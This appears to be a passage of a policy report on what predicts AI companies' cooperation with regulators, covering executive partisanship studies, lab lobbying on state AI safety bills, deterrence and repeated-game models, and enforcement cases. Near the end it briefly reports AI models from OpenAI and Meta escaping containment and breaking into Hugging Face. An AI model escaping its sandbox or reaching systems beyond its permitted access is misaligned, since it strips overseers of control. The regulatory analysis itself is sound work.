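Fewer and Tarakci (2025), in *CEO Political Partisanship and Corporate Misconduct*, studied the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies from 2010 to 2018. They found that strong partisanship was associated with more misconduct, whichever party the executive favoured.

Fewer and Tarakci found that firms with the most partisan chief executives were nearly 50% more likely to engage in misconduct than firms with less partisan ones, according to Radical Compliance's *Does Partisanship Breed Misconduct?* (2024). For example, if a firm with a less partisan executive had a 20% chance of a penalty, a firm with a strongly partisan one would have a chance of nearly 30%. They counted each penalty of at least $5,000 from a federal, state or local authority as an incident of misconduct. They identified 365 firms with at least one incident, and the median firm had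 four. They measured partisanship by donations and adjusted for the executive's age, gender and years in the job, and for the company's financial performance.

Fewer and Tarakci argue that neither liberal nor conservative values encourage misconduct, according to Georgetown University's *New Featured Research Article*. They think people who identify strongly with either side tend to see themselves and their organisations as morally superior and to disregard the people they harm, which makes misconduct easier to rationalise. To measure this attitude, they counted words such as "I", "me", "mine" and "righteous" on calls with investors. This measure is rough, since a founder may say "I" a lot because they made the decisions.

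A bigger weakness is the use of penalty counts, which also depend on the enforcer. Steel's study of the SEC found that firms aligned with the party in power faced less enforcement. But that bias should help partisans of one party and hurt those of the other, so it can't easily explain why strong partisans on both sides had more penalties. More plausibly, outspoken executives attract attention from regulators of every kind.

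### Where the studies disagree

By contrast, *Leading by Ideology* (Dalal, 2024), a working paper, reports "some evidence" that firms with more Republican-leaning chief executives committed more environmental violations. The Environmental Protection Agency was also more likely to investigate firms with conservative chief executives.

Some of the disagreement may come from measurement. Suppose strong partisans of either party have a 15% chance of a violation and moderates have a 10% chance. If 60% of Republican executives are strong partisans but only 20% of Democratic ones are, the Republicans' average is 13% and the Democrats' is 11%. A researcher who recorded only party would find a Republican effect, even though only the strength of partisanship mattered. Republican executives may also be more common in industries that pollute. Since Fewer and Tarakci combined many kinds of offence, a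 party difference in environmental cases could be hidden in their total.

Researchers still disagree about whether conservative values themselves lead executives to break environmental rules. To settle this, they would have to compare equally partisan Democrats and Republicans in the same industry.

Republican executives look better on some other measures. The companies they run have effective tax rates about 2% higher, according to the University of Georgia's *Study finds firms' tax rates are tied to CEOs' politics*. Chan reports that politically conservative boards were more likely to dismiss a chief executive after financial misconduct. Treating either party's executives as more law-abiding in general would be a mistake.

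Chief executives' political donations may not reflect their beliefs at all. *Are CEO Political Donations Linked to the Risk of SEC Enforcement Actions?*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Cao, Naughton, Rogo and Zhang, reports that chief executives' personal donations rose by 88.9% in years when, as the SEC later established, their firms had misreported their finances. Donations jumped in the first year of misconduct and went mainly to candidates for the House of Representatives, who face election every two years and so need money often. Gifts to presidential candidates did not detectably increase. Among chief executives whose firms the SEC pursued, those who gave more were less likely to be sued personally.

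On this account, executives donate to protect themselves, so misconduct leads to donations rather than the reverse. That could explain part of what Fewer and Tarakci found, depending on how one scores the donations. An executive who buys protection from powerful members of both parties would look less partisan, even while appearing to be a bigger donor.

Donations may also hide misconduct. *Negation of Sanctions* found that, among executives accused of fraud, an extra $10,000 a year in donations was associated with fines lower by 1.88% of annual pay and bans 53 days shorter. If companies get similar leniency, penalty records understate misconduct at firms whose leaders donate heavily, and the effect of partisanship could be larger than Fewer and Tarakci's estimate.

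### Three beliefs that matter for AI companies

Political donations measure at most one of three beliefs that could affect how an AI company's leader treats regulators. A leader who thinks advanced AI is dangerous is likely to be more willing to let testers examine models. One who thinks governments shouldn't regulate speech would probably resist Ofcom and eSafety. Party loyalty, which donations do measure, would probably affect cooperation mainly with American agencies, because the regulators in London, Brussels and Canberra don't answer to either American party.

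Musk shows why one score for "ideology" would mislead. He has called himself a free speech absolutist and has also supported AI regulation for more than 20 years. As these two beliefs would predict, xAI signed a model testing agreement with CAISI, and X fought the online safety regulator eSafety for years. But X does not refuse many removal requests and xAI does not take safety seriously, which is the opposite of what the same beliefs would predict.

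Musk's clearest statement on AI law came in August 2024, when he said California should probably pass SB 1047, though he called it "a tough call". According to Fox Business' *Elon Musk endorses California AI regulation bill*, the bill would have required safety testing and safeguards from developers that spent more than $100 million on a model. It would also have let the state sue if a model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. xAI still scored poorly on safety in 2026, which isn't surprising, since Musk could endorse the bill with one post on X, but a safety team needs funding every year.

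### From SB 1047 to SB 53

OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 in a letter to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener. The company argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because the risks concern national security and differing state laws would slow innovation. Google also opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it, and Meta raised concerns.

Anthropic was less enthusiastic about California's SB 1047 than its reputation suggests. It sought amendments, and Fortune (2024) reports that the company was heavily involved in keeping burdensome legal obligations out of the final version. Before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the amended bill, Anthropic told him that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it wasn't certain.

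Anthropic supported Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. In its endorsement, Anthropic (2025) said the law would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed, and would create a "level playing field". Wiener said it could be hard to tell where many AI companies would stand on safety, but "Never Anthropic", according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. However, Anthropic's position on his first bill had been hard to tell. SB 53 was also easier to support after lawmakers narrowed it to satisfy opponents. They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

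OpenAI lobbied against SB 53. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2025), asked Newsom in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had announced that it would sign the Code and was already working with CAISI, so the proposal would have made it compliant with California's rules almost automatically.

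The letter helps explain how a company can oppose a safety law and still welcome testers. OpenAI offered its cooperation with CAISI as a reason for California to require less of it. Lehane reasonably argued that federal testers have security expertise and access to sensitive information that a state lacks. But a company can leave a testing agreement more easily than it can avoid complying with a law.

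New York's RAISE Act, which requires safety plans and incident reports, met similar resistance. *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* reports that tech companies and universities bought advertisements against it that may have reached more than two million people. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a weaker version than the legislature had passed. Jack Clark, who leads Anthropic's policy work, had also criticised the bill. Anthropic's support for regulation depends on the particular law, so a regulator who inferred it from the company's general statements about danger would sometimes be wrong.

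### Illinois and Massachusetts in 2026

In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposing bills in Illinois. The bill OpenAI backed would have shielded developers from liability even if a model caused death or serious injury to 100 or more people (Fortune, 2026). Both companies later supported SB 315, which requires annual independent audits (Terms.Law, 2026). Nathan Calvin, a critic of OpenAI at the advocacy group Encode, was pleasantly surprised that OpenAI endorsed SB 315, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026).

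OpenAI hoped to turn the California, New York and Illinois laws into a national standard, a plan Lehane calls "reverse federalism". Under its June blueprint, Congress would adopt the substance of those laws and then stop states from making their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

Massachusetts is the harder test because its Senate went further than Illinois. In July it passed a requirement that leading developers undergo independent reviews of catastrophic risk at least every 120 days. Ryan (2026) explains in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that the results would be public, but the state couldn't use them to halt development. The reviewers would judge a model's dangers independently of the company's own safety rules, whereas Illinois auditors mainly check whether a company follows those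 rules.

Anthropic called the Massachusetts AI safety bill "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI objected that the bill's frequent reviews would delay models that could help defend against cyberattacks. Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of state policy, compared the Illinois audits to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Google also opposes the review requirement.

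OpenAI endorsed a weaker Massachusetts bill than the version Anthropic preferred. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that it lacked that version's independent testing and enforcement by the attorney general. However, Agency Checklists (2026) reports that a Senate committee's July text let the attorney general sue. If OpenAI endorsed that text, the two companies were closer on enforcement than Axios suggests.

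In August, the same week that Ryan reported OpenAI's objections, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that it wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity and monitoring for serious incidents while companies train and test models. These positions are compatible, because OpenAI seems comfortable with rules that make a company monitor its own models or keep its own promises, but not with a state law that lets private evaluators apply their own standards every four months.

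The Massachusetts requirement may never become law. It is part of a large economic development bill, and the House version omits it (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). The bill will expire if negotiators don't agree by 5 January 2027. The House majority leader doubts that the legislature will finish every outstanding bill (Lisinski, 2026, *Lower your expectations*).

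The table compares these positions with the access each company has given testers.

| Company | Position on state AI bills | Access for testers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Softened SB 1047, then leaned towards it; supported SB 53 and the Massachusetts reviews | CAISI and METR |
| OpenAI | Opposed SB 1047, SB 53 and the Massachusetts reviews; supported the Illinois audits | CAISI, METR and other private evaluators |
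| Google | Opposed SB 1047 unless amended; opposes the Massachusetts reviews | CAISI and METR |
| Meta | Raised concerns about SB 1047; gave SB 53 mild praise after it passed the legislature | METR, but no CAISI agreement |
| xAI | Musk endorsed SB 1047 | CAISI, but not METR's 2026 pilot |

A company's positions on bills are a poor predictor of whether it gives testers any access, since all five companies have done so. They may better predict how much access it gives. Anthropic, the strongest supporter of regulation among the five, has given METR broader access than OpenAI has given its evaluators, but one company isn't enough to establish a pattern.

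Altman's ideology also does not easily explain OpenAI's changes of position. He ran the company when it opposed SB 53 and when it asked California to strengthen the law a year later. In between, its models broke into Hugging Face. Altman may have changed his mind about the danger, or OpenAI may have needed to repair its reputation.

### Sincere support and strategic support

Supporting regulation can be in a company's interest. Darren Kimura, who runs a firm that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposals for California would push more costs onto smaller developers and could create a "moat" around established ones. He also thought the protections might be necessary. OpenAI had already spent heavily on such safeguards, so a law requiring them would cost it less than it would cost a company starting from nothing.

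Anthropic's support for SB 53 could also reflect either self-interest or its beliefs about danger. A law that formalises what a company already does requires little change from that company and binds its rivals. But Anthropic also warned that without such a law, competition would give developers growing incentives to weaken their safety programmes. Less than six months later, it dropped its own pledge to pause, citing competitors. This suggests that the warning was sincere, but it also shows that Anthropic weakened its own safety commitments despite its beliefs about danger.

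Both companies also warn about powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Dario Amodei argues that developers of such models can't revoke access or update safeguards after release. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say that rules based on this concern could amount to regulatory capture by protecting the largest companies from competition. Amodei's point is technically correct, but it also suits the interests of his company, which sells access to closed models.

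Regulators have good reason to care which motive is stronger, because a company that supports rules for strategic reasons will probably cooperate only while they hurt its rivals more. A sincere supporter should keep cooperating even when the rules hurt it more. The best evidence would come from cases where belief and interest conflict, such as a company backing a rule that hurts it more than its competitors, or disclosing a serious incident that nobody else would have found. Anthropic's refusal to drop its conditions for the Pentagon suggests that it will sometimes accept losses for its beliefs, although that dispute was with a customer, not a regulator. Records of private lobbying would also help, because a company can praise a bill in public while asking legislators to weaken it.

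The Massachusetts bill may soon provide a test of Anthropic's sincerity. If it expires in January, Anthropic could still commission independent reviews every 120 days and publish the results. Its work with METR already comes fairly close to this. Doing so would be strong evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic would be taking on a burden that its rivals would not. Not doing so would be weaker evidence of insincerity, since Anthropic could believe that the reviews are valuable only when every developer has to undergo them.

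## Market position, exposure and penalties as predictors

Economists usually start from something like the assumption that money alone predicts how companies respond to regulation. If that were true, regulators would not need to know whether Anthropic's support for safety laws is sincere. In the deterrence model, which the economist Gary Becker proposed for crime in 1968, a company complies with a rule if complying costs less than the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. The same idea extends beyond fines to exposure, meaning how much business a company could lose in a country.

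### How the deterrence model works

Gray and Shadbegian (2005), in *When and Why do Plants Comply?*, write the model as an equation for a factory's profit:

profit = revenue − production costs − compliance costs − (penalty × chance of a penalty)

A factory can comply to different degrees. Each further step costs money but lowers the chance of a penalty, so the factory stops when the next step would cost more than it saves. The same reasoning can explain why a company answers only part of an information notice. Suppose a company answers the easy questions and faces a 40% chance of a A$650,000 penalty for leaving out the rest. Answering the rest would save it A$260,000 in expected penalties, so it will leave those questions blank if the work costs A$300,000.

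The table compares the penalty that X agreed to in Australia with the AI Act's 3% maximum for a company with $10 billion in turnover. It shows the most a company should be willing to spend on complying, if complying removed all risk of the penalty.

| Chance of the penalty | A$650,000 penalty | $300 million fine |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | A$6,500 | $3 million |
| 10% | A$65,000 | $30 million |
| 50% | A$325,000 | $150 million |
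| 100% | A$650,000 | $300 million |

If answering an Australian notice cost millions, as X said answering Ofcom's did, a company would save money by ignoring it, even if the penalty were certain. Under the European maximum, a few per cent chance of being fined would be enough to make answering worthwhile. But a fine can be lower than the 3% maximum, and the Commission has yet to fine a model developer under the act, so companies have to guess both how likely a fine is and how large it would be.

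A fixed penalty is also a much heavier burden for small companies. A$650,000 is 13% of a year's revenue for a company that earns A$5 million, and 0.013% for one that earns A$5 billion. That fits the Australian cases, in which four small companion companies answered their notices and X left questions blank. However, Gray and Shadbegian point out that a fine may not fully deter a company in financial distress, since it would go bankrupt if caught.

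The simple model predicts less compliance than researchers usually find. Regulators have few inspectors and limited penalties, yet most firms seem to comply. Gray and Shadbegian describe one explanation, a 1988 model by Harrington in which the regulator rarely inspects a group of cooperative firms and heavily inspects a group of uncooperative ones. Firms then comply more than the immediate penalty would justify in order to stay in the cooperative group. The AI Office has created a similar incentive by warning that developers outside the Code of Practice may receive more requests for information.

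### What a company can lose besides a fine

Losing access to a market can cost far more than a fine. If a company earns $2 billion a year in Europe, a one-in-ten chance of losing that market for a year is an expected loss of $200 million in revenue. A $300 million fine would have to be about 67% likely to match that. The true loss would be smaller, because the company would also stop paying to serve European users.

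Customers can also punish a company by boycotting its products, which Gray and Shadbegian treat as an additional penalty. A government can switch to another supplier. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands despite that risk, so potential losses do not always determine whether a company cooperates.

Adding these costs makes the model more realistic but harder to test, because with enough hidden costs it can explain any decision after the fact. It can predict decisions only where outsiders can estimate the costs beforehand, and a company's sales in a country are much easier to estimate than the value of its reputation.

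### How one fine affects other companies

Fining one company can change how others behave. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, analysed nearly 33,000 monthly water pollution readings that 217 large American pulp and paper mills had to report from 1990 to 1996. They estimated how a mill's chance of exceeding its pollution limit changed after the local regulator had fined any mill, and how much more it changed if the regulator had fined that mill itself. They adjusted for inspections, the mill's size and its usual record.

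One additional fine cut the chance of a violation statewide by about 64% in the following year and about 27% in the year after. The first-year reduction at the fined mill itself was only slightly larger, at 67%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Mills therefore seem to have learned almost as much from a neighbour's fine as from their own. Formal orders and warnings without a fine had no detectable effect.

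These estimates come from only 24 fines, averaging $48,000, imposed by eight of the 23 authorities. A regulator that starts fining may get tougher in other ways at the same time, which would make the fines look more effective than they were. Violations were also rare to begin with, at about 1.2% of readings.

The size of a fine seemed to matter less than whether there was one. A 1% larger fine was associated with 0.11% fewer violations, so doubling a fine would cut violations by only about 7%. But most of the variation in fine size came from whether there was a fine at all, and the largest fine was $600,000. These results are therefore weak evidence that a $300 million fine would deter AI companies little more than a small one.

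Australia shows little sign of a similar effect. After eSafety penalised Twitter partly for withholding safety staffing figures, Apple and Google also left theirs out of a later report. But X was still challenging its penalty in court at the time, so other companies had reason to doubt that it would be upheld.

### Pressure from neighbours and customers

The deterrence model does not explain why some companies do more than the law requires. Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton (2003), in *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance*, looked for reasons by studying 14 pulp mills in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States. They interviewed managers at every mill, and regulators and activists at many of them, and collected pollution data for 1998 and 1999. Nine North American mills released on average only 38% of the organic pollution that their permits allowed. Mills still differed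 widely, with the three cleanest releasing 23% as much organic pollution as the three dirtiest.

American regulators punished violations more harshly than the other regulators did, but American mills were not consistently cleaner. Kagan and colleagues attributed the remaining differences mostly to managers' attitudes and to "social license" pressures from local communities and environmental activists. Profits also had a delayed effect, as mills whose parent companies had higher profit margins in the early 1990s generally polluted less at the end of the decade.

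Fourteen mills is a small sample, and the researchers chose some for their reputations. They also judged managers' attitudes themselves, though before analysing the pollution data. Tighter regulation had already brought large improvements at all the mills, so the comparison can't show how they would have behaved without it. Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham (2009) studied trucking in *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough*. Trucking companies are often small, and the public pays them little attention. An obscure chatbot company is probably more like a trucking firm than a pulp mill in this respect.

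Customers can also push companies towards breaking the rules. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 stations in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so stations could not compete on price. Drivers who failed were 11% less likely to return the next year.

Bennett and colleagues counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles and adjusted for the car's age, mileage, make and model, and for the neighbourhood. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so this increase meant that roughly one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed passed instead. New stations responded about four times as strongly to competition as established ones.

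The best evidence of cheating comes from a change in the test, which mechanics could manipulate more easily for cars built before 2001. For those cars, each rival station raised the pass rate by about 0.25 points, while for newer cars rivals made almost no difference. Bennett and colleagues use stations that tested only their own fleets, and so had no customers to lose, as evidence that nearby stations matter only where there is competition. But the fleet stations' pass rates fell by about 0.8 points for each nearby station, so something else about crowded areas may also affect pass rates.

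Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research linking fierce competition to cheating among carmakers. AI companies face a similar temptation when users want something a regulator forbids, such as a chatbot without age checks. Competition for users should have less effect on whether companies answer information notices, because few customers know or care whether they do.

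### OpenAI and DeepSeek before the same Italian regulator

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has dealt with two AI companies that had very different amounts to lose. At the end of March 2023, it blocked ChatGPT over OpenAI's handling of personal data. The Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023) gave OpenAI until 30 April to be more open about how it used data, strengthen people's data rights, and address the legal basis for training its models on personal data. OpenAI published more about its data processing and gave users certain rights to opt out, according to DW, and ChatGPT returned to Italy before the deadline.

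On 28 January 2025 the Garante (2025) asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, what it trained its models on, and whether it stored data in China. DeepSeek had 20 days to answer but replied in two, saying that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority found this "entirely unsatisfactory" and blocked the chatbot the same day (Garante, *Intelligenza artificiale*, 2025). DeepSeek also said it had removed its app from the app stores, but Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation* notes that its position conflicted with the evidence the authority had gathered.

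Differences in exposure fit this contrast well. OpenAI was selling subscriptions and had just set up an Irish subsidiary, while DeepSeek offered a free chatbot that had become popular only days earlier. But the requests also differed. OpenAI received a list of changes that would end a block already in force, while DeepSeek received questions. DeepSeek may also have had nobody ready to deal with European regulators.

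OpenAI's cooperation had limits too. In December 2024 the authority announced a €15 million fine, mainly for training on personal data without an adequate legal basis and for not informing people properly, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The regulator also alleged that OpenAI had never run the public information campaign the authority had ordered. If so, OpenAI made the changes it needed to get back into Italy but skipped a requirement that was due after ChatGPT had returned, as the deterrence model would predict.

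OpenAI asked the Tribunale di Roma (2026) to annul the Italian data protection authority's fine. The court suspended the fine in March 2025, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and annulled the whole decision a year later. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court ruled only on jurisdiction. Under EU data protection law, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European establishment leads cross-border cases. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its main establishment in February 2024, nine months before the Italian decision, so the case should have moved there.

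The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law, and the Irish regulator may still decide that. But any company estimating its expected penalty should now include the chance that a court will annul the fine. At even odds of annulment, a €15 million fine amounts to an expected penalty of €7.5 million. A company with enough European business to justify a subsidiary can also influence which regulator handles its case.

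### DeepSeek's other regulators

In February 2025, DeepSeek acknowledged neglecting some of South Korea's data protection rules, according to Reuters' *New downloads of DeepSeek suspended in South Korea, data protection agency says* (2025). It paused new downloads while it worked with the authorities. During the regulator's inspection, it began checking users' ages and let them opt out of having their data used for training.

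The inspection found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to another company, Volcano. Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reports that the regulator recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts and appoint a representative in South Korea, and gave it ten days to accept. A refusal could have led to a formal investigation. DeepSeek accepted the recommendations in part and resumed downloads on 28 April, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. The regulator later entered the case in a government competition for good administration, so it had some reason to describe DeepSeek's cooperation favourably.

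DeepSeek then cooperated in Italy as well, with a different authority. In June 2025 the competition authority, AGCM, began investigating whether DeepSeek adequately warned users that its chatbot can produce false information. AGCM closed the case in December in return for binding commitments, eleven months after DeepSeek had said it did not operate in Italy. GALA's *Transparency of Information and Generative Artificial Intelligence* lists the commitments, which include a permanent warning in Italian, further warnings on legal, medical and financial questions, and an Italian translation of DeepSeek's terms.

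AGCM also investigated the French developer Mistral and a chatbot service called NOVA AI over similar warnings. All three companies offered commitments, and *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on "hallucination" risks* (2026) confirms that AGCM closed the cases without finding an infringement. DeepSeek and Mistral both scored poorly on the Future of Life Institute's safety index, yet both settled with AGCM. Adding a warning takes little effort, while answering the Garante could have required DeepSeek to defend where it stored its data and what it trained on.

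Timing may explain DeepSeek's different responses better than the cost of complying does, because the South Korean regulator also asked it to change how it handled data. DeepSeek had about ten weeks to resolve the issues with that regulator, but it answered the Italian one within two days, when it was first getting worldwide attention. Neither explanation assumes that DeepSeek is generally cooperative or uncooperative.

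### Clearview AI and the fines it ignored

Clearview AI, an American company, collects photographs of faces from the internet and sells face searches mainly to American police. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million the next year because Clearview had not complied, and the Dutch authority imposed €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview replied that it had no offices or customers in the EU and that European data law did not apply to it. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, saying that Clearview had ignored the European authorities.

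These fines total almost €96 million, but in the deterrence model the expected penalty is much lower, because a regulator that can't seize a company's assets may never collect. If the chance of collecting is 2%, the expected penalty is under €2 million. Clearview behaved differently in its home market, where it settled an Illinois lawsuit in 2022 by agreeing to stop selling access to its database to most private companies across the United States.

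Clearview did appeal in Britain, where a tribunal accepted its argument about jurisdiction and overturned a £7.5 million fine in 2023. A higher tribunal ruled in October 2025 that British data law did apply to the company. Because the argument was serious enough to win once, lack of exposure is only part of the explanation for how far Clearview cooperates with regulators.

Clearview ignored the fines and Chub AI left Australia. Companies with more to lose usually stay and deal with the regulator, sometimes by suing it. Meta, TikTok and X all have large British businesses and took Ofcom to court. A company with a large business in a country has more to fear from a penalty, but complying also costs it more every year and it gains more from a favourable ruling. Exposure is therefore a better predictor of whether a company will engage with a regulator than of whether it will do what the regulator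 wants.

Blocks have produced quicker results than fines when the company had much to lose. OpenAI changed ChatGPT within a month of the Italian block, and X complied in Brazil after three weeks of defiance. Both companies contested fines for much longer because they could keep operating in the meantime. However, blocks also cut off users who did nothing wrong, and Italy's block did not persuade DeepSeek to answer the Garante.

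### Why the leading labs cooperate

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the most capable models and also have the best records on voluntary commitments. One possible reason is that a company with a lead can hire the staff and accept the delays that cooperation requires. This is consistent with the delayed effect of profits on pulp mills and the leniency of new vehicle testing stations. But Anthropic doesn't fit this explanation, since it opened its models to government testers in 2024, when it was much smaller than Google. All three have also made their most expensive promises, such as pausing development, depend on what competitors do. A leading company may therefore be able to fund testing and reports but still be unwilling to give up its lead.

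Business customers could also give a company a reason to cooperate, since a bank that builds its services on a model doesn't want a regulator to withdraw it. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, but so do Cohere and IBM, which scored far lower than Anthropic on the White House commitments. Mistral also sells to businesses and came last in the safety index. Business customers may reward a good record, but selling to them doesn't guarantee one. They also see little of how a company answers regulators unless the company publishes the results.

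A leading lab may support a law because it hopes to burden rivals, but that motive does not explain well why a lab would answer questions or let in evaluators. This voluntary cooperation costs the company money but not its rivals, unless the practice later becomes law. Membership of the Frontier Model Forum does not help separate these explanations, because most members are large companies that sell to businesses and stand to benefit from rules based on what they already do.

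A company whose market position changed while its customers stayed the same would provide better evidence. If leading the market makes a lab more cooperative, a lab that fell behind should start to restrict testers and publish less. Meta's record is weak evidence against this, since it became more open in 2026 although it was behind the three leaders and still earned most of its money from advertising.

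## What the differences mean for overseeing frontier labs

Regulators tend to know more about the AI companies that disclose more. In July 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had escaped containment. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out that the silence of Google DeepMind, xAI and others did not mean their models had never done so. Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) reported that Meta disclosed a similar breakout within days. A regulator relying on voluntary disclosures would have worried about these three companies and had no reason to look at the others.

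Hiding an incident can also be cheaper than disclosing it. Suppose that disclosure leads to an investigation that costs a company $10 million, and that outsiders discover one in five hidden incidents, which then lead to the same investigation. Hiding an incident then costs $2 million on average. Disclosure would be cheaper only if companies caught hiding an incident also paid a penalty of more than $40 million, since a one-in-five chance of losing $50 million costs $10 million on average. California's maximum penalty for failing to report an incident is $1 million.

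### Persuasion first, penalties later

Responsive regulation is a strategy in which the regulator begins with persuasion, escalates only when a company doesn't cooperate, and eases off when it does. The political scientist John Scholz worked out its logic in 1984 by treating enforcement as a repeated game. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite developed the idea in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which arranges a regulator's options as a pyramid. Advice and persuasion form the wide base, because regulators should use them most. Warnings come next, followed by civil and criminal penalties, and the loss of a licence to operate is at the top.

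Ayres and Braithwaite argued that persuasion works better when the regulator can impose a severe sanction as a last resort, because both sides know that refusal can lead to it. The EU's AI Office follows this pattern by preferring technical dialogue to formal powers. Ofcom also followed it when it accepted commitments from X on hate and terror content.

In Shimshack and Ward's study of paper mills, warnings without a fine had no detectable effect. But 15 of the 23 authorities in the study imposed no fines in seven years, so many of the warnings carried little threat of one. This weakens the study as evidence against gentle methods.

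### The repeated game

In each round of a simple version of Scholz's game, the company chooses to comply or evade, and the regulator chooses to be lenient or strict. The payoffs here are illustrative.

| | Regulator is lenient | Regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
| **Company complies** | 3 each | Company 1, regulator 4 |
| **Company evades** | Company 4, regulator 1 | 2 each |

If the company and the regulator play only once, the company does better by evading, no matter what the regulator does, and the regulator does better by being strict. Each ends up with a payoff of 2, although both would prefer 3.

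Repetition can change this if the regulator plays tit for tat, which means starting out lenient and then copying the company's previous move. Let *w* be how much the company values the next round compared with the present one. A company that evades once and then complies again gains 1 now (4 instead of 3) and loses 2 in the next round (1 instead of 3). Evading therefore doesn't pay if 2*w* is at least 1, so *w* must be at least 0.5. A company that plans to evade forever faces the same threshold, because complying is at least as good only if

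3 / (1 − *w*) ≥ 4 + 2*w* / (1 − *w*)

| Value of the next round (*w*) | Total from always complying | Total from always evading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 12 |

At 0.3, evading is worth about 13% more than complying, so the company evades from the first round.

A lab racing to release a model may well value the future that little. If it believes the next few months will decide who leads the market, it has little reason to care about a regulator's goodwill next year. Racing can also raise the payoff from evading. If skipping a safety delay were worth 4.5 instead of 4, one evasion would gain 1.5, and cooperation would last only if *w* were at least 0.75. Safety measures do cause such delays. OpenAI said that stronger security for training and testing its models had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports.

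Regulators can get labs to give more weight to the next check by holding it sooner. A lab that values a benefit a year away at 0.3 of the same benefit now would value one a quarter away at about 0.74, the fourth root of 0.3, if it discounts at a constant rate. Quarterly checks could then sustain cooperation that annual checks could not, but only if the regulator also responds within the quarter. Enforcement can be much slower, as in Australia, where X's penalty came more than three years after the notice.

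The game also assumes that the regulator notices every evasion. If it notices only 40% of them, the company loses an average of 0.8*w* per evasion, which is less than the 1 it gains, however patient it is. Even with *w* at 0.8, the regulator would have to notice at least 62.5% of evasions to deter them. Regulators that can't check a company's answers will therefore struggle to make tit for tat work.

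### Objections to responsive regulation

Frontier labs and their regulators have had few dealings so far, and some of those regulators may lose their powers. CSIS notes that a December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A company that expects a judge or Congress to remove a state's powers has less reason to build goodwill with that state's regulators. Regulators in many countries deal with the same few labs and could share what they learn, but how a company treats one authority has often been a poor predictor of how it treats another.

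American regulators also lack a severe sanction to use when milder ones fail. AI developers hold no licence that a state could revoke, although CSIS notes that OpenAI advocated licensing in 2023. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.01% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion a year.

In the game, if harsher sanctions cut the company's payoffs by 2 whenever the regulator was strict, the threshold for *w* would fall to 0.25, and cooperation would last even when *w* is 0.3. The European Commission's power to withdraw a model comes closest to such a sanction, but it will deter companies only if they believe the Commission would use it on a product that millions of Europeans rely on.

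Another danger is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Frequent, friendly dealings with a few companies and a shortage of experts both make it more likely. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement California's law, lists its contributors' later jobs. One writer now works at the state office that receives incident reports, another at Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Nothing suggests that any of them acted improperly, but regulators and labs are hiring from the same small group.

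Ayres and Braithwaite proposed to counter regulatory capture by giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator and a place in negotiations. The state AI laws do nearly the opposite by keeping incident reports confidential, partly for security reasons. Companies can also influence the rules before any regulator applies them. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied against it.

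Finally, officials who can choose when to escalate may use that power against their political opponents. Steel found that the SEC brought fewer enforcement actions against firms aligned with the party in power, and a federal court in California found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Published criteria and a right of appeal would limit such abuse, but they would also slow the regulator down, which makes tit for tat less effective.

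### Three state laws

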